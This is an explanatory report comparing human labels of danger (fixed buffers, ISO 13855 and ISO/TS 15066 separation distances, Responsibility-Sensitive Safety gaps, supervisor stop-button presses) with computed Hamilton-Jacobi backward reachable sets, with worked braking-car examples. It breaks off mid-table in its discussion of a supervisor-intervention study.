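# Can human labels of danger stand in for backward reachable unsafe sets?

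## Failure sets, backward reachable sets and what counts as approximating one

In control theory, a backward reachable set is the set of states from which a system is no longer guaranteed to avoid a failure, however well it acts. A car heading towards a wall ten metres away at motorway speed is already in such a state. Engineers use these sets to design collision-avoidance rules and safety filters, which check each action a robot is about to take and replace the unsafe ones. The usual method for computing the sets, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, is named after a partial differential equation. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) lists automatic aircraft landing, aerial refuelling and quadrotor control among the method's applications.

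Computing a backward reachable set requires a mathematical model of how the system moves and an exact definition of failure. Many systems have neither, so people rely on judgement instead. For example, a designer draws a zone around a machine, a supervisor presses a stop button, or a safety driver takes the wheel. Each act marks some states as dangerous and, by omission, the rest as acceptable. Whether such labels can stand in for the computed set depends on how well the labelled and computed regions overlap, and assessing that requires a definition of each.

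### States, controls and disturbances

The state of a system is the list of numbers that, together with its inputs, determines what it does next. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, use a small race car whose state has five numbers, two for position and one each for heading, speed and turning rate. The dynamics are a rule, written ẋ = f(x, u, w), that gives the rate of change of the state x. The control u is whatever the system can choose within its limits, which are called its control authority. The race car can gain or lose at most 1 m/s of speed each second. The disturbance w is any outside influence, such as wind, a slippery patch or another vehicle. The analyst has to state a range for the disturbance but doesn't have to predict it.

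The failure set contains the states in which the harm has already happened. A margin function ℓ(x) describes this set by taking negative values inside it and positive values outside. The usual choice for ℓ is the signed distance to the set's boundary.

Bansal and colleagues define the backward reachable set as the states from which some disturbance strategy drives the system into the failure set at some moment before a fixed horizon ends, whatever control the system applies. Any other state is recoverable, meaning that some control policy keeps the system out of the failure set against every disturbance in the stated range. Bansal and colleagues reserve "set" for states that reach failure exactly at the end of the horizon and use "tube" for states that reach it at any moment along the way. Safety analysis nearly always needs the tube, so "backward reachable set" means the tube from here on.

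The order of the clauses matters because "some policy works against every disturbance" is a stronger demand than "for every disturbance, some control works". Under the second wording, the controller knows each gust before it arrives, and a drone with that foresight would have more recoverable states than a real one. Foresight for the disturbance would also distort the set, so Bansal and colleagues limit the disturbance to non-anticipative strategies, which may respond to past and current control but not to future control. Responding to current control still gives the disturbance a slight advantage. Bansal and colleagues use this to represent the worst possible wind for the control chosen, not a wind that really reacts to the pilot. In many simple systems, it makes no difference which side chooses first. *Demonstrating Numerical Convergence to the Analytic Solution of some Backwards Reachable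 Sets* (Mitchell, 2004) gives the main case, in which control and disturbance enter the dynamics as separate added terms.

When the model includes a disturbance, a state is in the set if the *worst* disturbance forces failure from it. The system may well escape under a milder disturbance. If a person watches a drone recover from such a state, the drone was lucky, and its recovery doesn't mean the computed set was wrong. Membership means certain failure only in a model without disturbances.

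### The equation and what its terms do

Set membership is yes or no, and equations handle quantities more easily, so the standard method is to measure how close the system comes to failing. The safety value function V(x, t) is the smallest margin ℓ that the system will reach between time t and the horizon T, when the control acts to keep that margin as large as possible and the disturbance acts to reduce it as much as possible. If V(x, t) is below zero, the system fails at some point in that interval.

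The idea is simplest when time moves in steps. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) gives the recursion

V(x) = min{ ℓ(x), max over u of min over w of V(next state) }.

The margin a system can keep, V, is the smaller of its current margin, ℓ, and the best margin it can guarantee from the next step. A computer starts with V = ℓ everywhere, so that only the failure set is negative, and applies this rule repeatedly. On the first pass, a state next to the failure set turns negative if, for every control, some disturbance can push the system into the failure set. The negative region grows by another step on each later pass until every state on its edge has a control that leads away from it.

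In continuous time the same rule becomes the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs variational inequality, here in the form that Paudel and Borquez (2026), in *Estimation-Aware Reachability*, use:

min{ ∂V/∂t + H(x, ∇V), ℓ(x) − V(x, t) } = 0, with V(x, T) = ℓ(x),

where H(x, ∇V) = max over u of min over w of ∇V · f(x, u, w).

The gradient ∇V points in the direction in which safety increases fastest. Its product with f is the rate at which the value changes as the state moves, and H is that rate when the control maximizes it and the disturbance minimizes it. The term ∂V/∂t accounts for the shrinking time left. Where ∂V/∂t + H equals zero, the value stays constant along the path because the closest approach to failure still lies ahead. The other term, ℓ − V, is never negative, since the smallest margin over the whole future cannot exceed the margin now. Where it equals zero, the present moment is the closest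 approach. The outer minimum requires that neither term be negative and that at least one be zero at every state. The end condition applies when no time is left and only the present margin counts.

The zero level of the solution is the boundary of the backward reachable set. States with negative V lie inside the set, and states with positive V are recoverable. Paudel and Borquez count the boundary as unsafe, while Wang and colleagues count it as safe. The solution also gives the control that attains the maximum in H, which is the best escape manoeuvre from any state. A safety filter can leave the system alone while it is well away from the boundary and apply that manoeuvre when it reaches the boundary.

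### A braking car, worked in full

A car at distance d from a wall is driving toward it at speed v, so the state is (d, v). Until the car stops, the driver can choose any deceleration u between 0 and a, the most the brakes allow. There is no disturbance for now. The margin is the distance, ℓ = d, and failure means d < 0.

Under full braking the car stops after v/a seconds. In that time it covers v·(v/a) − ½·a·(v/a)², which comes to v²/(2a). Any gentler braking leaves the speed higher at every later moment and so uses up more road. The largest gap that the driver can be sure of keeping is therefore

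V(d, v) = d − v²/(2a).

This formula satisfies the inequality above. With a horizon long enough for the car to stop, V does not depend on time, so ∂V/∂t = 0. The partial derivatives of V are 1 with respect to d and −v/a with respect to v. The dot product of this gradient with the dynamics (−v, −u) is −v + (v/a)·u, which reaches its maximum of zero at u = a. The second term, ℓ − V, is v²/(2a), which is never negative, so the smaller of the two terms is zero, as required.

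With a = 5 m/s² and v = 20 m/s, the boundary lies at 400/10 = 40 m, so the car can stop from 45 m away with 5 m to spare but will hit the wall from 39 m. The failure set in this example depends only on distance, while the backward reachable set also depends on speed. Doubling the speed to 40 m/s moves the boundary out to 160 m. In Wang and colleagues' plots of a race car's computed safe region at several speeds, the region likewise pulls in from the edges of the track as speed rises.

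The boundary also depends on disturbances and on how far ahead the analyst looks. If the road slopes downhill by an unknown amount that can take up to 1 m/s² off the braking, the worst case leaves 4 m/s², and the boundary at 20 m/s moves from 40 m to 50 m. If the analyst looks only two seconds ahead, the computed boundary is 30 m, the distance a fully braking car covers in that time. A car at 35 m then counts as recoverable, even though it will hit the wall in the third second. The horizon has to be long enough that extending it would not change the result. For the race car, Wang and colleagues found that the solution stopped changing after five seconds.

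### Three things a person may mean by "dangerous"

Someone who labels a state as dangerous may mean that the failure has happened, that it has become unavoidable, or that the situation is uncomfortable. In the braking example these are three different places on the road. At 20 m/s, failure happens at the wall and becomes unavoidable 40 m before it. A passenger who dislikes braking harder than 2.5 m/s² will want the car to start slowing at 80 m, because 20²/(2 × 2.5) = 80. This kind of discomfort begins at the boundary of the backward reachable set for a car with half the maximum deceleration. Other kinds have nothing to do with stopping, such as a passenger's dislike of driving close to a lorry that is moving at the same speed.

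Only the second meaning matches the backward reachable set. Crash records mark danger in the first sense, so a person who labels from them will mark nothing between 0 and 40 m. People who press a stop button usually apply some mixture of the second and third meanings. The labelled margin is the region beyond the failure set that a person marks by drawing it, stopping the system or intervening. We cannot tell from its width alone which meaning the person applied.

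The failure set is open to the same confusion. In Bansal and colleagues' example, two aircraft are in an unsafe state when they are closer than the five miles of horizontal separation that the US Federal Aviation Administration requires. Two aircraft four miles apart have broken this rule but harmed nobody. Yet the same passage describes the resulting backward reachable set as the states that could lead to a collision, which is a much smaller set. The five-mile rule is a margin that people drew around collisions, and the computation adds a second margin around it. Wang and colleagues likewise include speed limits in the race car's specification, so a car doing 1.6 m/s in the middle of an empty track has formally failed. Neither choice is a mistake, but a person labelling the same scenes with contact in mind would disagree with the computation for reasons unrelated to dynamics.

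### Missed danger and false alarm

Once the failure set is agreed, a label can be wrong in two ways. A missed danger is a state inside the backward reachable set that is labeled safe, and a false alarm is a recoverable state labeled unsafe. A single rule can produce both. Suppose a supervisor brakes whenever the car would reach the wall within two seconds at its current speed. At 20 m/s the supervisor brakes 40 m from the wall, which is exactly the distance these brakes need. At 10 m/s the supervisor brakes at 20 m when 10 m is enough, so the states between 10 m and 20 m are false alarms. At 30 m/s the supervisor brakes at 60 m but the car needs 90 m, so the states between 60 m and 90 m are missed dangers.

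Missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm. If a car travelling at 20 m/s brakes one metre late, 39 m from the wall instead of 40, it hits the wall at about 3 m/s. If it brakes at 35 m, it hits at about 7 m/s. Braking one metre too early loses a twentieth of a second. A false alarm also leaves the system in a recoverable state, and somebody can correct the label the next day, whereas after a missed danger no later decision is certain to help. False alarms still matter, because a label that marks the whole road as unsafe misses no dangers but keeps the car parked.

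Researchers who train networks to approximate V build this asymmetry into the training. In *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025) add a final training phase that penalises the network more heavily for calling a state safe when it leads to failure, since such errors can be catastrophic on a real machine. They call these errors "false positives" because they treat "safe" as the positive answer. Most writing about alarms treats "danger" as the positive answer, so "false positive" there means calling a safe state dangerous.

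### What the computed set depends on

The error in a human label is measured against a reference set, so the quality of that reference matters. A computed set is exact only for the model that produced it. If the real brakes deliver 4 m/s² and the model assumes 5, the computation puts the boundary at 40 m instead of 50 m and treats ten metres of danger as safe. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, point out that engineers have mostly computed the set in advance and looked up its values while the robot ran. They argue that when the obstacles, disturbances or dynamics are not known beforehand, the guarantee is out of date if the set is.

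The standard theory also assumes that the system knows its own state exactly, but real robots work from noisy estimates. Paudel and Borquez point out that if a filter compares the estimate with the computed boundary, the true state may already have crossed the boundary by the time the estimate reaches it. Enlarging the unsafe set by a fixed amount would cover the error but cause needless stops wherever the estimate is good. They instead treat the estimate's uncertainty as part of the state, so the unsafe set grows and shrinks with that uncertainty. In simulation, this nearly eliminated the collisions that occurred with the ordinary method. Their guarantee holds for each instant separately, and they do not extend it to a whole journey.

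The next limit is the number of dimensions. Few systems have a formula as simple as the car's, so solvers store V at the points of a grid, and each added dimension multiplies the number of points. Wang and colleagues needed 122 × 82 × 72 × 13 × 17 points for the race car, about 159 million. They put the practical limit at around six dimensions on standard hardware. Faster chips have shortened computation times more than they have raised that limit. On a single workstation graphics card, Weekly and Bayen solve a standard three-dimensional pursuit problem in 9 milliseconds and a four-dimensional one in 16, fast enough to recompute the set while the robot moves. The four-dimensional grid has 31 points along each axis, a little under a million in all. At the same spacing, six dimensions would take almost 900 million points, and ten would take about 800 trillion. Learned safety value functions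 avoid the grid but lose its convergence guarantee.

Computing on a grid also introduces errors, which can make the unsafe set too small. Tabbara, Badr and Sibai (2025), in *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems*, ran an existing solver on two three-dimensional problems, a car that can only steer and an aircraft evading a pursuer, with grid spacings of 0.3 and 0.03. In both, the coarse grid produced a smaller unsafe set, marking as safe some states that the fine grid marked as doomed. The fine grid is an approximation too, so the comparison shows the direction of the error better than its size, and 0.3 is a crude spacing when the collision radius in the aircraft problem is 1. But finer grids don't remove the problem, because standard solvers converge to the right answer only as the spacing goes to zero, and at any particular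 spacing they don't guarantee which side of the true boundary the computed one falls on.

Mitchell had measured the size of such errors much earlier by comparing a solver with exact solutions, including one for two identical vehicles in pursuit and evasion. With a high-order scheme, the average error in that problem was under 3% of a grid cell and the largest was about one cell. A simpler scheme had errors of more than two cells. The worst errors occurred at the sharp edges of the set, which the simpler scheme rounded off. A one-cell error is harmless at a grid spacing of 0.03 but serious at 0.3, where it is nearly a third of the collision radius.

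Tabbara and colleagues propose a method that errs only in a known direction. It treats each grid cell as a whole instead of sampling one point in it. For every cell and control, the algorithm uses a known limit on how quickly neighbouring states can drift apart to find a region that must contain every state the cell could reach in one step. It then runs the recursion twice. The pessimistic run assumes the worst landing place in each region and yields a lower bound on V. If that bound is positive, the whole cell lies outside the backward reachable set. The optimistic run assumes the best landing place and yields an upper bound. If that bound is zero or below, the whole cell lies inside the set, provided that the system has a finite list of controls and the algorithm has tried them all. The algorithm splits any cells that neither run settles and tries again. If the model is right, counting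 the cells that remain unsettled as unsafe gives a set that may include safe states but leaves out no unsafe ones.

For the steering car, on a grid of 120 cells per axis, this classified about 83% of the cells. Like earlier methods, it scales poorly with dimension. On a related task, in which the system also had to reach a target, it classified between 88% and 98% of the state space for systems with two to four dimensions. For a five-dimensional bicycle model, it classified only 11.5% before running out of memory on an 18-gigabyte laptop.

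### Measuring the error

Average error in V is a poor guide to safety. Feng and colleagues show this with a simulated drone that must avoid the floor and the ceiling. A network trained only on the equation had a mean squared error of 7.81, and one trained only on sampled solutions had an error of 0.41. Although the second error was about nineteen times lower, no part of either network's claimed safe region passed a statistical test allowing at most one unsafe state in a thousand. A third network, trained on both sources, had an error of 0.009 and a verified safe region covering 24.6% of the state space, close to the true 26.2%. The location of the zero level is what counts, as Mitchell argued in 2004, and a function can be accurate almost everywhere and still put that level in the wrong place.

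Volume misleads in other ways. In the same study, a neural control barrier function (a function trained to identify a safe set) produced the largest safe region of any method for a simulated race car, but much of that region overlapped the failure set. For a 13-dimensional quadrotor near a pillar, the best method verified almost 94% of the state space as safe. Labeling every state safe would therefore be correct for more than nine in ten states but miss every dangerous one. Raw agreement between a person's labels and a computed set has the same weakness whenever danger is rare. It helps to report separately the share of doomed states labeled safe and the share of recoverable states labeled unsafe.

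*HJ-Gauss* (2026), which presents a reachability method based on random sampling, recommends a stricter form of reporting than an average error "that flatters the interior". The method should get the sign of V right everywhere outside a declared band around the boundary and return "undetermined" inside it. *Certified Approximation of Probabilistic Reachable Sets via Parabolic Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs Equations* (2026) obtains such a band for systems with random disturbances. Its method takes any sufficiently smooth candidate functions, however they were produced, bounds how badly they violate the equation, and uses that bound to calculate upper and lower limits on the true value. The limits widen in proportion to the time remaining.

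Human labels often already contain a band where the boundary is undetermined. If a supervisor stops the car at 55 m on one run and at 45 m on the next, both times at 20 m/s, the labels leave the ten metres between those points undetermined. That whole band is on the safe side of the 40 m boundary.

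## Fixed buffer zones drawn around a hazard

The simplest way to label danger is to draw a line at a fixed distance from the hazard and treat everything inside it as unsafe. Factories paint such lines on the floor around machines, and programmers do much the same by enlarging every obstacle on a robot's map by a set amount. The line depends only on position, but the backward reachable set also depends on speed and direction of travel, so a fixed line can match it only for a machine that always moves in the same way.

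### One width for every speed

The braking car shows how large the mismatch can be. With maximum braking of 5 m/s², the boundary of its backward reachable set lies v²/10 metres from the wall. If distance is plotted against speeds from 0 to 20 m/s, the set is the region under the curve v²/10, with an area of

∫₀²⁰ v²/10 dv = 20³/30 ≈ 267.

The units are metres times metres per second, and only the ratios between areas matter here.

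A buffer 10 m wide flags a rectangle of 10 m × 20 m/s, or 200 units. The curve crosses the buffer's edge at 10 m/s. Below that speed the buffer is wider than the car needs, and only 33 of the 100 units it flags are dangerous, while above that speed all 100 are. In total, 133 of the 200 flagged units are dangerous and a third are false alarms. The buffer also misses another 133 units, half of the true set. All of the missed states are at speeds above 10 m/s, where a crash does the most damage.

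A 40 m buffer catches every unsafe state, since 40 m is the stopping distance at the top speed of 20 m/s. But of the 800 units it flags, 533 are recoverable. For a narrower buffer, let β be its width divided by the stopping distance at top speed. The buffer then catches a share 3β − 2β^(3/2) of the unsafe states, and false alarms make up (2/3)√β of what it flags.

| Buffer width | Area flagged | Danger missed | Alarms that are false |
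|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 100 | 71% | 24% |
| 10 m | 200 | 50% | 33% |
| 20 m | 400 | 21% | 47% |
| 30 m | 600 | 5% | 58% |
| 40 m | 800 | 0% | 67% |

Catching the last few per cent of unrecoverable units means flagging many recoverable ones. Widening the buffer from 30 m to 40 m flags another 200 units, about 187 of which are recoverable.

These shares weight every combination of speed and distance equally, but a real car spends more time in some combinations than in others. A 40 m buffer barely restricts a car that spends nearly all its time at 20 m/s, because 40 m is exactly the right width at that speed. The same buffer would be unusable for a car that has to park beside the wall, because it would keep the car from parking there.

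### Heading

A fixed buffer also fails to account for direction of travel. Leung (2024), in *Decision-Making & Control for Safe Interactive Autonomy*, a university lecture course, uses the example of a Dubins car, which moves at constant speed and can only steer. Suppose its tightest turn has a radius of 10 m and it is approaching a long straight wall at an angle φ to the wall's surface. By the time it has turned parallel to the wall, it has moved 10 × (1 − cos φ) metres closer. It therefore needs 10 m of room when heading straight at the wall, 5 m at 60 degrees, 1.3 m at 30 degrees, and none when driving alongside the wall or away from it.

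A buffer that covers the head-on case has to be 10 m wide. If all headings count equally, about 82% of the states inside that buffer are recoverable.

### The smallest zone that misses nothing

To catch every dangerous state, a zone defined only by position must include every position where failure is unavoidable at *some* speed and heading within the machine's limits. For the braking car, the zone must be at least as wide as the worst-case stopping distance, V²/(2a), where V is the top speed and a is the maximum braking deceleration. At that minimum width, the car can still stop in time from two thirds of the flagged area in the distance-speed plane, whatever the values of V and a, because the area under a parabola is a third of the rectangle around it.

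A zone that raises no false alarms can include only positions where every speed is fatal. A stationary car can avoid the wall from any distance, so this zone is just the failure set, with no margin. Every width in between produces false alarms or misses unsafe states, and most do both.

Designers can also fix the buffer's width and limit the car's speed to suit it. A 10 m buffer misses no unsafe states if the car never exceeds 10 m/s. The drawback is then slower driving instead of lost space.

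### The separation distance in robot standards

Engineering rules for machinery also use a fixed buffer, but they calculate its width from a stated worst case for the motion. ISO 13855, a standard on where to place safeguards, sets the width as S = K·T + C. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) applies this formula to a light curtain, a row of beams that triggers a stop when something breaks them. K is a fixed approach speed, 1.6 m/s for a walking person or 2 m/s for a reaching hand, and T is the time the machine takes to stop. C is the allowance for how far a body part can reach through the curtain before being detected, and equals 8 × (d − 14) mm, where d is the width in mm of the smallest detectable object. At walking speed, a machine that stops in half a second needs a buffer of 800 + 128 = 928 mm if its curtain detects objects as small as 30 mm.

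ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share space with people, allows the distance to vary with the motion. Under its speed and separation monitoring mode, the robot has to stop before a person can reach it while it is still moving. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, set out the formula for the protective separation distance:

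Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr.

- Sh is the distance the person covers while the robot reacts and stops. With a constant walking speed it is 1.6 m/s × (reaction time + stopping time).
- Sr is the distance the robot covers before its brakes engage, which is its speed multiplied by the reaction time.
- Ss is the distance the robot covers while braking.
- C is the intrusion distance from ISO 13855.
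- Zd is the uncertainty in the person's measured position.
- Zr is the uncertainty in the robot's own position.

Himmelsbach and colleagues calculate this distance for a small KUKA arm moving at 2.5 m/s, leaving out the last three terms, and get 2.922 m. Their figures imply a reaction time of half a second and a stopping time of another half second. With those times, the person's walking accounts for 1.6 m of the total, the arm's motion before braking for 1.25 m, and its motion during braking for only 7 cm.

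The second edition of ISO 10218-2, *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), incorporates most of the requirements of ISO/TS 15066. Speed and separation monitoring is now in clause 5.14.5, and the formula for the separation distance is in Annex L. The annex is normative, so an application that claims to meet the standard must follow it where it applies. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2025 revision as refining the earlier calculation.

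### Why adding up distances gives a reachable set

The first three terms of Sp give the exact boundary of a backward reachable set under some strong assumptions. The person must walk straight at the robot, no faster than the assumed speed. The robot must keep approaching at its current speed until the brakes engage, then stop in a known time and distance without backing away or swerving. Only contact with a moving robot counts as failure. These assumptions leave one relevant action for each side, so solving the Hamilton-Jacobi equation no longer requires a search for the maximum and minimum, and the solution is a sum of distances. The remaining three terms widen the zone to cover errors in sensing.

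The buffer zone is wrong when one of the formula's assumptions is false. If the robot can retreat, some states inside the boundary are recoverable, so the formula raises false alarms. If the person runs at 3 m/s, they cover 1.4 m more in one second than the 1.6 m the formula allows, so the boundary is 1.4 m too close. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) attributes needless halts to the assumption that the person moves at constant velocity, and uses measurements of the person's acceleration to predict the smallest separation during a stop.

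Stopping time is harder to determine for some machines than for others. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* notes that a walking humanoid's stopping time depends on its balance controller and on where it is in its stride. The robot can also walk towards the light curtain, which adds its speed to the person's. The paper therefore reports a separation bound based on the worst measured stop, and does not call it certified.

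The formula also depends on what counts as failure. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, leave out the braking term Ss because their robot slows down instead of stopping. Its reduced speed keeps the force of any contact within the specification's limits for each body part, so only harmful contact counts as failure. In their tests, this cut cycle time by up to 15% compared with conventional safety equipment. They still had to allow for the slowest response of the camera and software, since a person can walk another 16 cm in every extra tenth of a second.

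Himmelsbach and colleagues propose removing the walking term when the approaching object is a driverless vehicle, which would shorten their example distance from 2.9 m to 1.3 m. They tell vehicles from people with a thermal camera and treat anything above 24 °C as human. Mistaking a hot motor for a person would cause only a false alarm. But one of their two sensors, which has a 90-degree field of view, could not detect a person more than 2 m away. A system that relied on that sensor could remove the walking term while a person was approaching.

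### What a fixed field costs in a factory

Many factories use the formula to set a zone once and then leave it alone. Bajrami and colleagues explain that engineers fix the protective field when they commission a robot cell, because every configuration has to pass acceptance testing. For a robot with constant deceleration a, they give the smallest allowable radius as

R = v·t + h·(t + v/a) + v²/(2a) + C,

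where v is the robot's speed, t the reaction time and h the walking speed of 1.6 m/s. The braking car's v²/(2a) appears again as the third term. A large field permits a fast robot, but passers-by keep stepping into it and stopping the work. A small field avoids those stops but requires a slower robot or harsher braking.

To choose between candidate fields, Bajrami and colleagues recorded where people walked over several shifts at two industrial sites, then replayed the paths against each field and counted the stops it would have caused. In one cell the method reduced the safety distance from 1.744 m to 1.435 m, and productivity across the two cells rose by 9% on average. The recordings affect only the choice among combinations of radius and speed that already satisfy the formula. How often people visit a spot does not change how dangerous it is to stand there.

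Zones that change with the motion can save much more time, at least in a laboratory. Bajrami and colleagues cite a controller that continually rescales its zones and that reduced total task time by up to 60.8% compared with a static version of ISO/TS 15066. Their own system leaves the robot's controller unchanged, and a safety engineer has to approve any new field.

Setting a separation distance doesn't require anyone to judge by eye where the danger begins. The walking speed comes from the standards, and the reaction and stopping times come from measurements of the particular machine. The engineer responsible for the risk assessment then decides whether the result is acceptable.

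### The following distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

On a road the hazard is usually another moving car. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, propose a set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, developed at the driver-assistance company Mobileye. Its minimum following distance on a single lane is

d = vᵣ·ρ + ½·p·ρ² + (vᵣ + ρ·p)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B),

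or zero if the result is negative. Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate by at most p while it responds and must then brake by at least b. The front car brakes by at most B.

For two cars travelling at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, p = 2 m/s², b = 5 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the minimum gap is 29.35 m. During the response time, the rear car covers 10 m at its initial speed plus 0.25 m from accelerating. It is then moving at 21 m/s and needs another 44.1 m to stop. The formula subtracts the 25 m that the front car travels while stopping. If the front car were stationary, the minimum gap would be 54.35 m. If the response time were also zero, the gap would be 40 m, which is the boundary for the braking car and the wall.

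The formula compares only the two stopping distances because the proof assumes that the front car can brake harder than the rear one. Under that assumption, once the cars reach the same speed, the front car is slower from then on, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. Without the assumption, the formula can give too small a gap. Suppose a car at 30 m/s that brakes at 10 m/s² is following one at 10 m/s that can brake at only 2 m/s², and the response time is zero. The stopping distances are 45 m and 25 m, so the formula gives a gap of 20 m. But the cars are closest after 2.5 seconds, when both are moving at 5 m/s, and by then the gap has shrunk by 25 m. A car that starts 22 m behind would crash, even though its gap is larger than the formula requires.

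When the gap becomes unsafe, the rules also allow the rear car the response time to react, then require it to brake by at least b until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The safe distance is defined so that the cars cannot collide during this manoeuvre. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the argument to a whole drive by induction, since each dangerous episode ends with the car at a safe distance or at a standstill. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) adds a formal proof that the lengthwise rules are safe and optimal, using KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions.

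As with the robot, fixing the manoeuvres in advance makes the formula possible. The formula gives the backward reachable set for a driver who responds late and then brakes at exactly b. A car that can brake harder or swerve into an empty lane can recover from more states.

A separate formula for oncoming cars accounts for direction by adding both stopping distances to get the required gap. Suppose both cars are doing 20 m/s, with the same response time and acceleration as before, and the car in its proper lane brakes at 3 m/s² while the car on the wrong side brakes at 5 m/s². The required gap is then about 138 m, nearly five times the following distance at the same speed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assign the lower braking rate to the car in its proper lane because they think the other driver is responsible for braking harder.

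The whole model depends on that judgement. A car boxed in on a motorway cannot guarantee that nobody will hit it, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that banning such situations would keep the car off the road. They therefore consider only behaviour that a careful driver should expect. Leung places several safety methods on a scale by what they assume about other road users, from a few particular behaviours, such as hard braking, to every possible reaction. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability can cover the full range, but Leung warns that overly conservative assumptions make a safety method impractical.

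The buffer can be too long or too short depending on the value chosen for B, the front car's maximum braking. If B is infinite, the rear car has to treat every car ahead as stationary and leave 54.35 m in the example above, which would hold up traffic. If B is set to 8 m/s² but the car ahead can brake at 10 m/s², the rear car needs 34.35 m and the buffer is five metres too short. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these parameters because they determine what drivers may assume about one another. They would allow different values for human and robotic drivers and for wet, icy or snowy roads, which helps only if the car can tell what kind of road it is on.

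## Interventions as evidence of a person's own safe set

A supervisor who decides when to press a stop button by imagining where the robot is heading is doing a rough reachability calculation. The presses should therefore cluster along the boundary of a backward reachable set, even though the supervisor never draws that boundary. The set depends on how the supervisor thinks the robot moves, and the real robot may turn or brake differently. *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams* (McPherson, Scobee et al., 2018) builds a model on this idea and uses it to infer these sets from people's interventions.

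### A supervisor with the wrong robot in mind

In the model, the supervisor has an internal version f_S of the robot's dynamics. Solving the Hamilton-Jacobi equation with f_S in place of the true f gives an internal value function V_S, which is the closest the imagined robot will come to the obstacle if it avoids the obstacle as well as possible. The supervisor steps in when V_S falls to μ, the margin they like to keep. People are less exact, so the model adds a normally distributed error w, and the supervisor intervenes at V_S = μ + w.

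McPherson and colleagues also assume that the supervisor is conservative, meaning that V_S is at or below μ wherever the real robot can no longer avoid the obstacle. Without noise, such a supervisor never misses a danger. A person can break this condition in the braking car example, where the true maximum deceleration is 5 m/s². A supervisor who believes the maximum is a_S will step in when the car is v²/(2a_S) + μ from the wall.

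| Speed | True boundary | Believes 4 m/s², no margin | Believes 5 m/s², margin 10 m | Believes 8 m/s², margin 15 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 10 m | 12.5 m | 20 m | 21 m |
| 20 m/s | 40 m | 50 m | 50 m | 40 m |
| 30 m/s | 90 m | 112.5 m | 100 m | 71 m |

The supervisor in the last column overestimates the brakes and compensates with a wide margin. This person intervenes at the right moment at 20 m/s, but 11 m too early at 10 m/s and 19 m too late at 30 m/s. Anyone who checked the labels only at 20 m/s would conclude that they matched the computed set.

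### Working back from the presses

To fit the model, McPherson and colleagues evaluate each candidate value function at the p points where a person intervened. The most likely margin μ is the mean of those values, and the most likely noise variance σ² is their variance. With these estimates, the normal density gives a likelihood of (2πe·σ²)^(−p/2), so the best candidate is the one whose values vary least across the intervention points. The candidates come from a library of value functions for robots with maximum turning rates between 0 and 3, and the true rate was 1.

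For the braking car, this procedure is a straight-line regression of intervention distance on v², with slope 1/(2a_S) and intercept μ. If all the interventions happen at 20 m/s, the slope can't be estimated, and the middle two supervisors in the table look identical. The simulated robots in the study all moved at a constant speed of 3 units, so the fit had to recover beliefs about turning from differences in position and heading. It could not show whether people allow enough for speed.

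Choosing the smallest spread also pulls the fit towards larger and more cautious-looking sets. Suppose a robot drives straight at a round obstacle of radius r from a distance D, measured to the obstacle's centre. With a turning radius R, the closest it needs to come is √(D² + R²) − R − r. Around D = 5, one unit of scatter in the distance at which a person presses becomes 0.86 units of scatter in this value if R = 3, but only 0.45 if R = 10. A larger R therefore gives a better score for the same scatter in presses. Presses from varied angles counteract this, as does McPherson and colleagues' requirement that the margin not be negative.

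Even a good fit would not show why a person intervened. One participant's presses best matched a turning rate of 0.75. That person may have thought the robot turned more slowly than it did, or may have disliked tight turns.

### Twelve supervisors

McPherson and colleagues recruited 12 people aged 18 to 29. Each drove a simulated Dubins car with a keyboard for a minute to learn how it handled, then watched cars heading for obstacles and chose where to intervene. These choices were the data for the fit. Finally, the participants supervised teams of cars driving back and forth across a screen with ten obstacles. A car had an 80% chance of detecting an obstacle and steering around it. The supervisor had to spot the failures from the cars' motion and remove the obstacle before a crash. Each removal lost the supervisor half as many points as a crash and made a new obstacle appear elsewhere, so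 supervisors had no incentive to clear the whole screen.

The teams differed in when a car began to steer away from an obstacle it had detected. Cars on the "standard" team began to turn at the boundary of the true backward reachable set, and cars on the "learned" team at the boundary fitted to that participant. The "conservative" team used the true dynamics but treated every obstacle as twice its actual size.

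The degrees of freedom in the main test imply that the analysis covered 11 of the 12 people. Of their 440 interventions in the second phase, 397 came while the car was still recoverable under the true model. The other 43, or 10%, came after the car had entered the backward reachable set. Each of those is a missed danger, because the person let the car pass through unrecoverable states before acting. In 115 interventions, the car was outside even the set computed for the doubled obstacle.

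If the values at the interventions were normally distributed, a late rate of 10% would put the average press about 1.3 standard deviations outside the true boundary. People would have to press 3.1 standard deviations outside it on average, more than double that margin, to be late once in a thousand times with the same scatter. The pooled figures do not show whether everyone was late occasionally or a few people were late often.

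In the last phase, a false positive meant removing an obstacle that every nearby car had already detected and would have avoided. To predict how often false positives would occur, McPherson and colleagues used the share of earlier interventions that fell in states each team would still enter.

| Team | Mean false positives | Relative to standard | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.54 | 100% | 100% |
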